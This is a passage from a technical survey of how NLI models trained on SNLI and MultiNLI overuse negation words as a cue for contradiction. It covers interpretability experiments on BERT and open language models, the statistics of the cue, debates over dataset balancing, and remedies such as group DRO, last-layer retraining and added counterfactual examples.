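Another solution is to reword a sentence to remove the negation word without changing the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used GPT-4o to do this for MultiNLI pairs in *UNMASK*. Their list of negation words included "no", "not", "never", "none", "nothing" and contractions such as "don't", but not "nobody". A second language model checked each edit, and in an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

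Removing the negation lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by an average of 7.9 percentage points, whereas a model that relied only on meaning should give nearly the same answer after such an edit. The effect met Ravuru and Srivastava's criteria for BERT and RoBERTa in all three training runs of each. Both models also predicted contradiction more often for entailment and neutral pairs with negation than for those without it. These results are direct evidence that models trained on MultiNLI overuse negation as a cue.

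The effect is modest, though, since a fall of 7.9 points would not change most confident predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava regard that figure as an upper limit because some edits removed several suspected cues at once. They did not train models on SNLI, where negation is a stronger clue to contradiction, so the effect there could be larger.

They also tested a narrower pattern, in which the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no". The odds of contradiction were ten times as high with this pattern as without it, compared with about three times for negation in general. The pattern failed the test for both models, but that is only weak evidence that the models ignore it. The average fall was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation in general, and only 1% of contradictions contain the pattern, so it may have failed because there were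 too few examples.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

All these methods change the text. Geiger and colleagues instead changed BERT's internal state to find out how it solved the negated MoNLI pairs, whose two sentences differ in one noun. A two-step procedure solves every pair by determining whether the premise's noun is more specific or more general than the hypothesis's noun, then reversing the answer if the sentences contain "not". The researchers wanted to know whether BERT stores the result of the first step and uses it in the second.

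They narrowed the search to 36 locations: BERT's 12 layers at each of three positions, namely the two nouns and a special marker whose final vector BERT uses to choose the label. Simple classifiers trained on the vectors could predict the relation between the nouns at almost every location. But a vector can contain information that the network never uses, so Geiger and colleagues also ran what they call interchange interventions:

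1. Run BERT on one pair and save the vector at a chosen location.
2. Run BERT on a second pair, but overwrite the vector at the same location with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and compare the output with what the simple procedure predicts.

In their example, the second pair contains "not" and goes from "trees" to "elms". The correct label is entailment, because something that is not a tree is not an elm. The saved vector comes from a pair that goes from specific to general, "pugs" to "dogs". If the vector stores the direction of the relation, swapping it in should make BERT process the tree pair as if it also went from specific to general. The "not" reverses that relation, so the output should change to neutral. A vector from another pair that goes from general to specific should leave the output unchanged. If both predictions hold across many swaps, the vector has the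 same role in BERT as the result of the first step has in the procedure.

Testing every location fully would have taken too much computing time. After some trial swaps, Geiger and colleagues chose the third layer at the hypothesis's noun and made about 7 million swaps there, one for every pairing of MoNLI examples. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap gave the predicted result. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, together about 9% of the dataset. If each swap had only a 50% chance of matching the prediction, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would have been less than one hundred-millionth.

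So the groups are not due to chance, but they may not reflect a general rule about nouns, since the largest contains only 13 of MoNLI's 69 more specific nouns. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation". They point out that the true extent could be greater, because BERT may store the relation in different places for different inputs and their search may have missed larger groups.

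A follow-up, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), swapped parts of vectors instead of whole ones. It took a BERT model trained on MultiNLI and then on MoNLI, and searched automatically for the directions in each vector that carried the relevant information. In the ninth layer, the search found 256 directions for the relation between the nouns and another 256 for negation. Swapping these gave the predicted result every time.

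In a further test, the part representing the relation could be split almost perfectly into two parts, one identifying each noun. BERT had apparently stored which two words it was comparing rather than an abstract fact about which was more general. The perfect score was also measured on the data used to find the directions, so it may overstate how well they work on new examples.

Both BERT models had been trained on MoNLI, so these experiments show what BERT can learn from suitable examples, not what it learns from SNLI. BERT trained only on SNLI had seemed to ignore the "not". She and colleagues list ignoring negation among several procedures that researchers could look for with the same kind of swap.

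### Attention heads that promote the wrong answer

General language models may have internal components that process negation correctly even when they answer as if "not" were absent. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with about 7 billion parameters each, none trained to follow instructions. The models continued prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and matching positive prompts in which "indeed" replaced "not". Each of the 162 questions had four wordings, and a model was right if it preferred the correct answer, such as "dog", to the wrong one, such as "frog".

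The models got 92% to 97% of the positive prompts right but only 45% to 58% of the negative ones. They were not simply guessing, because changing "indeed" to "not" shifted a model's preference towards the correct answer in at least 95% of cases, though often not far enough for the model to choose it.

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. They disabled all the heads from a chosen layer onwards by restricting each position to information from itself and the start of the prompt. The table shows the best result for each model.

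| Model | Accuracy with "not" | With later heads disabled | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Removing part of the network made every model better at negation, which is strong evidence that some later heads promote the un-negated answer. The gains are probably a little too high, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts they used to measure the gains. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so these heads do not explain every error.

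Other heads process negation correctly. In Llama-3.1, disabling heads around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on the negative prompts. For more than 80% of the prompts, attention output in the middle layers favoured words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". For more than 30%, it also suppressed words related to the phrase itself.

The harmful heads make a model answer as if "not" were absent, whereas a classifier that has learned the SNLI cue gives negation too much weight. The two also differ in origin, since Zhou and colleagues found signs of the heads' bias early in OLMo-2's pretraining, before any fine-tuning on SNLI. They studied only explicit markers such as "not" and note that they left out "nobody".

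The study shows that a model that gives a wrong answer may still have a means of processing negation. BERT's errors on MoNLI might also come from one mechanism overriding another, but testing this would require a similar experiment on a classifier trained on SNLI. Results from one set of prompts may not carry over to another, even in the same model. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) identified a few attention heads in GPT-2 Small whose removal made the model much less sensitive to negation on one dataset. Removing them had the opposite effect on a second dataset.

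## Why training picks up the cue, and what balancing can remove

Using negation as a clue to contradiction lowers a model's average error on SNLI, so ordinary training rewards it. The cue does harm only on text where negation occurs with a different mix of labels. Researchers disagree about how far to balance the training data. Balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn, but researchers can balance negation alone if they have enough varied examples.

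### Combining the premise with the cue

Suppose a model compares a hypothesis with its premise and gets a result that is three times as likely for an entailment as for a contradiction. The two labels are equally common in SNLI, so the odds are 3 to 1 for entailment, or a 75% probability if we ignore the neutral label.

Now suppose the pair also contains "no", "not" or "n't". Dasgupta and colleagues found that 58.4% of such pairs are contradictions and 20.0% are entailments, so the cue favours contradiction by 58.4/20.0, or 2.92 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

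entailment : contradiction = 1 (equal labels) × 3 (premise) × 1/2.92 (cue) = 1.03

The cue has almost cancelled the evidence from the premise, and "nobody" is a much stronger cue. Proebsting and Poliak found that 93% of its uses were in contradictions. Even if all the other uses were in entailments, the word would favour contradiction by 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* reports a more extreme split, with "nobody" appearing in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs in the whole training set.

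| Cue in the pair | Odds from the cue alone | Odds with the premise | Probability of entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | about even | 3 to 1 for entailment | 75% |
| "no", "not" or "n't" | 2.9 to 1 for contradiction | 1.03 to 1 for entailment | 51% |
| "Nobody" (93%) | at least 13 to 1 for contradiction | at least 4.4 to 1 for contradiction | at most 18% |
| "nobody" (2,368 of 2,381) | at least 182 to 1 for contradiction | at least 61 to 1 for contradiction | at most 2% |

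The two counts of "nobody" conflict, because 7% of the 592 uses Proebsting and Poliak counted would be about 41 exceptions in only a quarter of the corpus. It is unclear why the counts differ, but under both of them the word matters more than the premise.

Training pushes a model towards these combined odds. The usual penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If 82% of the pairs in the third row are contradictions, a model that ignored "Nobody" and gave entailment a probability of 75% would have an average penalty of 1.18, compared with 0.48 for a model that used the word.

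The 3 to 1 figure is invented, and independence is a strong assumption. Independence means that, among pairs with the same label, negation is equally common whatever the comparison with the premise suggests. But a good comparison already takes "not" into account, so multiplying by the cue's odds would count the same word twice. The calculation therefore describes a model that compares the sentences crudely. Strong evidence from the premise can also outweigh the cue. If the comparison favoured entailment by 1,000 to 1, the 13 to 1 odds for contradiction from "Nobody" would still leave about 75 to 1 for entailment.

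### When the cue starts to hurt

On new text with the same mix of labels as SNLI, the model that uses the cue will make fewer mistakes. If "nobody" is instead equally common with every label, the word carries no information about the label, and 75% of the pairs whose premise evidence favors entailment 3 to 1 are entailments. A model that still answers "contradiction" is wrong on 75% of these pairs instead of 25%.

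The cue can also mislead. When Hossain and colleagues added "not" to both sentences of SNLI pairs, 22.2% of the resulting pairs were entailments and only 8.0% were contradictions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regression models face a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test error, so using the feature can improve performance on data from the same source.

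Models can raise their overall accuracy by using such cues, so *Stubborn Lexical Bias* takes about 50 words linked to each label and compares accuracy on examples with and without the word's usual label. Three RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SNLI did better on examples with the usual label, and for each model the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was below one in 10²². Some of the gap may come from poor examples. The paper notes that captions rarely make clear what someone's "favorite" thing is, so an entailment or contradiction containing that word may be of lower quality.

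Gardner and colleagues tested individual words on a version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that had been fine-tuned on SNLI. They entered a single word as one sentence and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it and the 50 with the weakest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the strongly linked words, by 12.5 percentage points for contradiction, 14.7 for entailment and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that such unnatural inputs may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

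### How a model can fit rare examples and still fail

Even when a training set contains exceptions to a cue, a model may not learn to handle new ones. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on 206,175 MultiNLI pairs. They divided the pairs into six groups by label and by whether "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" was present. The smallest group, entailments with negation, had 1,521 pairs. BERT labelled at least 99.9% of the training pairs correctly in every group. On new pairs, its average accuracy was 82.5%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 65.7%.

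Giving the rare groups more weight will not help much once a model already fits them perfectly, because the problem is how it fits them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that a model large enough to fit every example tends to learn the solution that requires the least memorisation.

Suppose a spurious clue gives the right label for 950 of 1,000 training examples, while the feature that determines the label is hard to detect and gives the right label for only 850. A model that relies on the clue has to memorise 50 exceptions, compared with 150 for a model that relies on the proper feature. Both can reach perfect training accuracy, but the model that relies on the clue will fail on new examples where the clue is wrong. Training favours the clue only if it holds for a large majority of examples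 and is easier to detect than the proper feature.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this with 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of which followed the clue. The best small model got 28.5% of its worst group wrong, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. The harm from larger size disappeared when they replaced the clue with noise or made the groups equal in size. They also proved a result for linear classifiers under certain conditions, one of which is that the clue holds for at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples. A large enough classifier then gets at least two-thirds of its worst group wrong, while a small one trained with extra weight on the rare groups can keep that error below a quarter.

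In that setting, weighting does not change the large classifier's solution. A linear classifier that can separate the training examples perfectly ends up with the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples, however the examples are weighted. Deleting examples from the common groups changes the solution because it leaves fewer examples that a model relying on the proper feature would have to memorise. In recognising hair colour in celebrity photos, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. With weighting and all the data, the error exceeded 60%.

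This reasoning suggests that "nobody" and "not" should affect models trained on SNLI differently. A model that always answers "contradiction" for "nobody" has to memorise only 13 of 2,381 pairs, so comparing the hypothesis with the premise would require less memorisation only if it were more than 99.5% accurate. For "no", "not" and "n't", always answering "contradiction" fails on about 42% of pairs, so the comparison would need to be only more than 58.4% accurate. This fits the finding that putting "nobody" in front of a hypothesis changed almost every prediction to contradiction, whereas "not" often had little effect. The match is suggestive at best, because the theory concerns linear classifiers and a clue that every example contains in some form.

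Large models are not necessarily worse on rare groups. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the size of image and language models under ordinary training, without weighting by group. Larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better, and larger pretrained models consistently improved on MultiNLI. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that increasing size did harm when they also weighted the rare groups. Pretraining may also matter, because a model that already represents meaning well may rely less on shortcuts, but this is a conjecture.

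### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner and colleagues based their significance test on the assumption that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. They call a task that meets this standard a "competency problem", because a competent reader would not judge a text by one word.

They model the way writers create links between words and labels as a process of rejection. A writer draws an example from an ideal source in which a word is equally common with two labels. If the word appears with the less favoured label, the writer discards the example with probability r and draws again. For every two examples containing the word, one with each label, the writer keeps the favoured one and, on average, 1 − r of the other. The favoured label's share is therefore

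1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

which rises from 50% when r is 0 to 100% when r is 1. With three labels, and the same r for both less favoured ones, the formula becomes 1/(3 − 2r). To produce the 58.4% for "no", "not" and "n't", SNLI's workers would have to discard 64% of the entailments and neutral sentences with these words. The 93% for "Nobody" requires 96%.

Gardner and colleagues use drawing and discarding sentences to model the outcome of writing, not how people actually write. In this model, collecting more data in the same way does not help, because r stays the same. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if they share habits, for instance because they all read the same instructions.

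One objection is that some of these links are legitimate. People use "not" to deny things, so it naturally appears in contradictions. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, cite "not" as a clue to contradiction that some would call genuine, unlike "cat", which SNLI links to the same label for no good reason.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the link between negation and contradiction partly to workers' habit of negating the premise and partly to the effect of negation on meaning. They estimated each feature's probability of necessity, which is the chance that the label changes when the feature is replaced. To do this, they had a language model replace the feature in 20 random examples and then relabelled the results. The estimate was 0.8 for negation and 0 for exclamation marks planted as an artificial clue. Twenty examples is a very small sample, but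 0.8 is close to the 76% that Hossain and colleagues found for SNLI's negated contradictions.

A model should ignore exclamation marks but not negation. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI data that they had subsampled to remove the link between each feature and the label, then measured how easily a simple classifier could recover the feature from the model's internal vectors. The score for exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for negation stayed at 2.6. As they erased information about negation from the vectors, accuracy on the task held steady at first and then dropped suddenly. Balancing can thus remove a word's link with a label while leaving the model able to detect the word, as one would want for negation.

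### Equal frequency and equal meaning

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two properties that are easy to confuse. A word is uninformative if its presence does not help predict the label. A label is invariant to a word if changing the word never changes the label. Eisenstein illustrates the difference with artificial restaurant reviews such as "the pizza is great" and "the sushi isn't disappointing".

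If the reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" will predict praise, although replacing it with "sushi" leaves the sentiment of any given review unchanged. This is a spurious link in the ordinary sense, and another group of reviewers might reverse it. "Isn't" is the opposite case. Suppose that 10% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones contain it:

| Wording | Share of favourable reviews | Share of unfavourable reviews |
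|---|---|---|
| "is great" | 90% | 0% |
| "isn't disappointing" | 10% | 0% |
| "is disappointing" | 0% | 90% |
| "isn't great" | 0% | 10% |

Once the corpus is balanced, "isn't" no longer predicts the label on its own, but adding it to a review still reverses the sentiment. Balancing therefore does not imply that a model should give the same answer with and without negation.

The table also shows how much stricter the standard of Gardner and colleagues is. "Great" appears in 90% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones, so it still predicts the label. Both words would be uninformative only if half the reviews of each kind contained "isn't", which would not happen in a natural collection. Each additional kind of word adds another such condition, and Eisenstein concludes that a corpus meeting all of them would be extremely rare.

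The example gives a designer no more reason to balance "isn't" than to balance "great". Eisenstein writes that singling out negation "requires additional justification", which must come from knowledge of the task.

### Where balancing runs out

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing single words is both too little and the start of a process with no good stopping point. They use a training set of four phrases, with + for praise and − for criticism:

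| Phrase | Balanced for single words | Balanced for pairs of words as well |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | + | + and − |
| "very bad" | − | + and − |
| "not good" | − | + and − |
| "not bad" | + | + and − |

In the middle column, each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still get every phrase right by memorising the word pairs. It may then label "not very good" as praise because it contains "very good", and it can only guess at "good" on its own. Preventing this requires balancing the pairs too, as in the last column, but then "not good" is praise as often as criticism, so a model can't learn to predict the label from the phrase.

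The same happens with longer texts. If a designer balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, each whole text is one of those combinations and must appear equally often with every label. In NLI, the caption about a man singing and the hypothesis "nobody is singing" would have to be labeled entailment as often as contradiction. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balance in between removes all the spurious links and keeps the useful ones.

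*Stubborn Lexical Bias* found the same problem in SNLI itself when it reweighted the training pairs to even out the labels for 3,866 words at once. The average gap between a word's label shares and one third fell from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points, but the gap for 200 randomly chosen two-word sequences rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points. RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted data still did better when words appeared with their usual labels (p < 10⁻¹³).

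Weighting works poorly for a nearly perfect clue such as "nobody". To bring contradictions down to a third of the total weight, the 13 "nobody" examples that aren't contradictions would together need twice the weight of the 2,368 that are. Each of the 13 would then count about 364 times as much as a contradiction, and a large model could memorise them all.

These results are a strong case against trying to balance everything, but not against balancing a few chosen words. The four phrases remain learnable when only the single words are balanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious links and improve performance on new data. Gardner and colleagues apply their standard only to simple features, though they admit that what counts as simple is somewhat arbitrary.

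Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that balancing would deprive models of useful defaults. Someone who asks who the US president is, without naming a year, usually means the current one, and a model should know that. This argument is weaker for negation in NLI because the premise always supplies the context. When the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, the correct label is neutral, so defaulting to contradiction would be wrong.

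### Balancing negation alone

For negation, the theory best supports balancing the labels among pairs that contain negation words, while keeping those words in the data and leaving most other words at their natural frequencies. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues similarly proposed balancing artifacts across labels instead of eliminating them.

The justification Eisenstein asks for could be that meanings are more stable than frequencies. "Not" reverses a statement in any kind of English text, but how often writers use it to contradict a premise depends on who is writing and why. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, goes further, stating that negation is linked to contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. The studies it cites measured NLI datasets, not everyday disagreements, so the claim about more natural text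 needs better evidence. If negation does make contradiction more likely in the text a model will eventually handle, training on a balanced set will make the model slightly less accurate on that text.

Joshi and colleagues argue that balancing helps with necessary features mainly because it gives a model more examples of rare constructions, such as double negatives. In their experiments with word overlap, another necessary feature, a model trained only on balanced high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, because the two kinds of pair required different knowledge. Besides equal numbers, a corpus balanced for negation would likewise need variety within each label, including pairs with negation in both sentences and pairs with negation only in the hypothesis.

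Deleting examples is therefore a reasonable way to balance some cues but useless for others. SNLI has roughly 2,000 entailments with "no", "not" or "n't", enough to keep a balanced set of about 6,000 pairs. For "nobody", deleting contradictions until they made up a third of the pairs would leave about 20 pairs with the word in the training set. Gardner and colleagues warn that filtering could effectively remove such a word from the data. Balancing "nobody" without deleting anything would take about 4,700 new entailments and neutral pairs, and the people or programs that write them could introduce new cues.

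## Experiments that rebalance or add training examples

Researchers have tried to weaken the learned link between negation and contradiction by giving more weight to training examples that don't fit it, and by adding new examples of this kind. On MultiNLI, weighting all groups of examples equally barely helps, but a method that keeps shifting weight towards the group with the largest errors raises accuracy on the worst group from about 66% to 78%. Adding examples works very well for test pairs of the same kind, but there is little evidence that it helps on other text.

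### Balancing groups instead of labels

SNLI and MultiNLI already have almost equal numbers of each label, so equalising the labels, a common remedy for skewed datasets, changes them very little. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this remedy on MultiNLI and three other datasets in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Deleting MultiNLI examples until the labels were exactly equal removed only 309 of the 206,175 training examples. Accuracy on the worst group was 67.6% without balancing, 64.9% after the deletions, and 68.0% when the labels were equalised by weighting instead. The training data were almost identical in all three cases, so differences of two or three points in these experiments may be chance.

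The groups formed by label and negation are what need balancing. A designer can even out the labels among SNLI's pairs with "no", "not" or "n't" by downsampling, which deletes pairs from the larger groups at random. The alternative is to keep every pair and multiply its penalty during training by a weight:

weight = (1/3) / (the label's share of the pairs with negation)

The table uses the group sizes estimated earlier from the counts by Dasgupta and colleagues.

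| Label | Pairs with negation | Share | Left after downsampling | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 6,000 | 58.4% | 2,000 | 0.57 | about 3,400 |
| Entailment | 2,000 | 20.0% | 2,000 | 1.67 | about 3,400 |
| Neutral | 2,200 | 21.6% | 2,000 | 1.54 | about 3,400 |

Downsampling removes about 4,200 pairs, less than 1% of the corpus, while weighting keeps them all. With either method, the three words are no longer associated with any label. To keep the labels equal over the whole corpus, the pairs without negation need weights too, but these are all within 2% of 1.

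Neither upweighting nor downsampling works for "nobody is", which Román Jaimes found only in contradictions. There are no examples with other labels to upweight, and downsampling would delete the phrase from the data. Pooling "nobody" with more common words like "no" and "not" would hide the problem without fixing it, because nearly all the upweighted entailments would contain those words and "nobody" would still predict contradiction.

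### Group distributionally robust optimisation

The best-known alternative to fixed weights is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on their six MultiNLI groups. Idrissi and colleagues give the size of each group in the training set:

| Label | Without negation | With negation | Share of examples with negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 | 76.1% |
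| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 | 10.4% |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 | 13.6% |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, or penalty, over all examples. Entailments with negation make up only 0.7% of that average, so a model can do badly on them at little cost. Group DRO instead minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L(θ, g)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L(θ, g) for its average loss on group g. Switching abruptly from one worst group to another makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q and adjust the weights gradually. Each step of training works as follows:

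1. Pick one of the six groups at random and draw an example from it.
2. Increase that group's weight according to the loss on the example: q ← q × exp(η × loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment.
3. Rescale all six weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to q.

Suppose that entailments with negation have a loss of 2.0 and the other five groups have a loss of 0.2. All the weights start at one sixth, and η is 0.1. After ten draws from each group, the weight for entailments with negation has grown by a factor of exp(2), or 7.4, and the other weights by exp(0.2), or 1.2. After rescaling, entailments with negation have 55% of the total weight, up from 17%. The weights stop shifting once the losses are equal, and if another group's loss then rises above the rest, its weight grows instead.

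Fixed weights based on group size can't adapt in this way, and the smallest group is not always the hardest. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, report that ordinary models tend to do worst on neutral examples with negation, although entailments with negation are rarer. There may also be no fixed weights that would give the same result. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not. They construct a two-example case where the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but training with any fixed weights gives 1.0.

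Group DRO did not help at first, because BERT fitted nearly every training example and left almost no loss for the method to reduce. It helped only when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after three passes through the data instead of twenty.

| Training | Passes | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 20 | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary | 3 | 82.8% | 66.0% |
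| Group DRO | 3 | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With early stopping, group DRO removed about a third of the errors in the worst group but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points, so the improved model would score slightly worse than the original on an ordinary leaderboard. The two groups that have negation but a label other than contradiction make up only 1.7% of the data, so even a 12-point gain on both would raise the average by only 0.2 points.

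A model probably can't reach perfect accuracy in every group, because some of the labels are wrong. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 examples from two MultiNLI groups on which a group DRO model was most confident and found that 17 had incorrect labels.

Jones and colleagues also let an ordinary model decline to answer when it was unsure. When it answered only the half of the test set it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 77% to 95% on the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% on the worst group. The model was therefore confident in many of its mistakes on the worst group. A strong cue pointing to the wrong label would produce this pattern, but so would mislabelled examples.

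### Why simple balancing gains little on MultiNLI

Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with two simpler ways of balancing the same six groups. They tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and ran each combination five times.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.6% |
| Equal groups by deletion | 68.9% |
| Equal groups by weighting | 69.6% |
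| Group DRO | 78.0% |

On the other three datasets, which concern photographs and online comments, simple balancing did about as well as group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues attribute the difference to the rarity of the negation cue, which appears in only 7% of MultiNLI examples, so the model has to learn a good deal about language from the rest. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves six groups of 1,521, a total of 9,126 examples, or 4.4% of the training set. Losing so much data cancels most of the benefit of removing the cue.

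Weighting has a similar drawback. Idrissi and colleagues sampled examples so that each group was equally likely, which raises entailments with negation from 0.7% of the training examples to 16.7%. Their best run stopped after two passes. By then, each of these entailments had been drawn about 45 times on average, while more than a third of the entailments without negation had not been drawn at all. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier found that equal weighting lowered average accuracy from 82.8% with ordinary training to 81.2%, and worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%. They concluded that it overemphasised the rare group.

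Both teams made examples with negation as common as examples without it, which is a much more drastic change than balancing the labels among the examples with negation. The milder approach, used above for SNLI, would weight MultiNLI examples with negation by 0.44 for contradictions, 3.2 for entailments and 2.5 for neutral examples, and leave negation in 7% of the data. The poor results for equal weighting are not evidence against these milder weights.

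### Methods that do not need group labels

A short program can sort examples into groups with and without negation by searching for a list of words. Methods that work without group labels are more useful when that list is incomplete or when nobody has identified the cue.

*Just Train Twice* (2021) proposes training a first model briefly, on the assumption that it will mostly learn the easy cues. Its mistakes should then include many of the exceptions to those cues, so a second model trains with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. But the first model will also get difficult and mislabelled examples wrong, and these receive extra weight too.

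More recent methods often retrain only the last layer of a trained network, the layer that turns the network's internal features into a label. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that this requires group labels, or some substitute for them, only for a held-out set. One such method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), uses a held-out set with groups of equal size.

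*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHORD, a method that doesn't need group labels. CHORD starts with an ordinary fine-tuned BERT and finds examples whose internal features resemble those of another label more than those of their own. Several other pretrained models also divide the examples into typical and unusual ones. CHORD then suppresses the features that distinguish the two sets and checks which unusual examples move back towards their correct label. It gives these examples extra weight when retraining the last layer.

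The table gives the MultiNLI results that Li and colleagues report. For each competing method, they used the published result or their own reproduction, whichever was better.

| Method | Group labels needed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 82.1% | 68.1% |
| Just Train Twice | validation set | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| DFR | validation set | 82.1% | 74.7% |
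| CHORD | none | 81.4% | 75.3% |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 81.4% | 77.7% |

CHORD uses no information about negation, yet it achieves about three-quarters of group DRO's improvement. Its lead over DFR is only half a point. Li and colleagues repeated the last-layer training ten times on the same fine-tuned BERT, so the small variation they report (0.11 points) excludes differences between fine-tuned BERT models.

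*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each training example helps or harms accuracy on the groups in a held-out set, and weights the examples accordingly. It reports outperforming group DRO on MultiNLI while using group labels only for the held-out set.

Some of these gains are hard to reproduce. Idrissi and colleagues got 67.5% from Just Train Twice, no better than ordinary training. Ravuru and Srivastava also found almost no gain (62.5% versus 62.1%). Retraining only the last layer lowered their BERT's worst-group accuracy to 37.9%, far below the 74.7% in the table. They had balanced the data for several automatically discovered cues at once, which may explain the difference. SCER, a method that uses the negation groups directly, reached 73.9%. Their worst group had only 87 test examples, so each of these figures has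 a margin of error of about ten points.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested their MultiNLI models on SNLI. BERT scored 80.3% when trained with SCER, 80.1% with ordinary training, and 75.4% with Just Train Twice. However, SNLI's test set contains too little negation to show much improvement.

### Adding comparisons to SNLI

New examples can supply exceptions that the corpus lacks. Dasgupta and colleagues used their comparison pairs for this, such as those about which person is more cheerful. They set aside 40,000 pairs for training, about 7% of SNLI's size, and tested the InferSent network on 2,000 others.

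They first took a network trained on SNLI and trained it further on the comparisons alone. It got 99.8% of the test comparisons right, but its SNLI accuracy fell from 84.8% to 56.4%. They then trained a new network on SNLI and the comparisons mixed together. It was also almost perfect on the comparisons, and it scored 85.0% on SNLI. A network can therefore learn the exceptions without losing accuracy on ordinary pairs, as long as its training continues to include both.

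The test comparisons combined words from the training comparisons in new ways, so Dasgupta and colleagues also tried unfamiliar words. The network had learned something more general than a list of sentences, since its accuracy was 82.0% with nouns that had never appeared in training and 83.2% with random vectors in place of real words, compared with about 48% for the network trained only on SNLI.

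Another experiment showed a limit to this. Some noun phrases appeared in training only in comparisons that contrasted "more" with "less". When these phrases appeared in comparisons that differed only in word order, the network got 67.7% right, compared with 95.8% for phrases it had never seen, because it had learned to associate the familiar phrases with one kind of sentence. New examples of negation could have the same drawback if each word appeared in only one construction.

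The added comparisons do not balance negation across the corpus either. About a third of them contain "not", and half of those are labelled entailment and half contradiction. Adding these to the SNLI pairs that contain "no", "not" or "n't" reduces the share of contradictions only from 58% to about 54%. The neutral share falls from 22% to 9%, because none of the comparisons are neutral. The near-perfect score is thus no evidence that the network stopped using negation as a cue elsewhere, since it may just have learned to treat comparisons differently.

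### Counterfactual pairs written by crowd workers

In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to make small edits to SNLI examples so that a different label became correct. The original and the edited version form a counterfactual pair. If the worker edits only the premise, the same hypothesis appears with two labels, so a model can't label both examples correctly from the hypothesis alone. The training set contains 8,300 examples, 1,700 of which are the originals.

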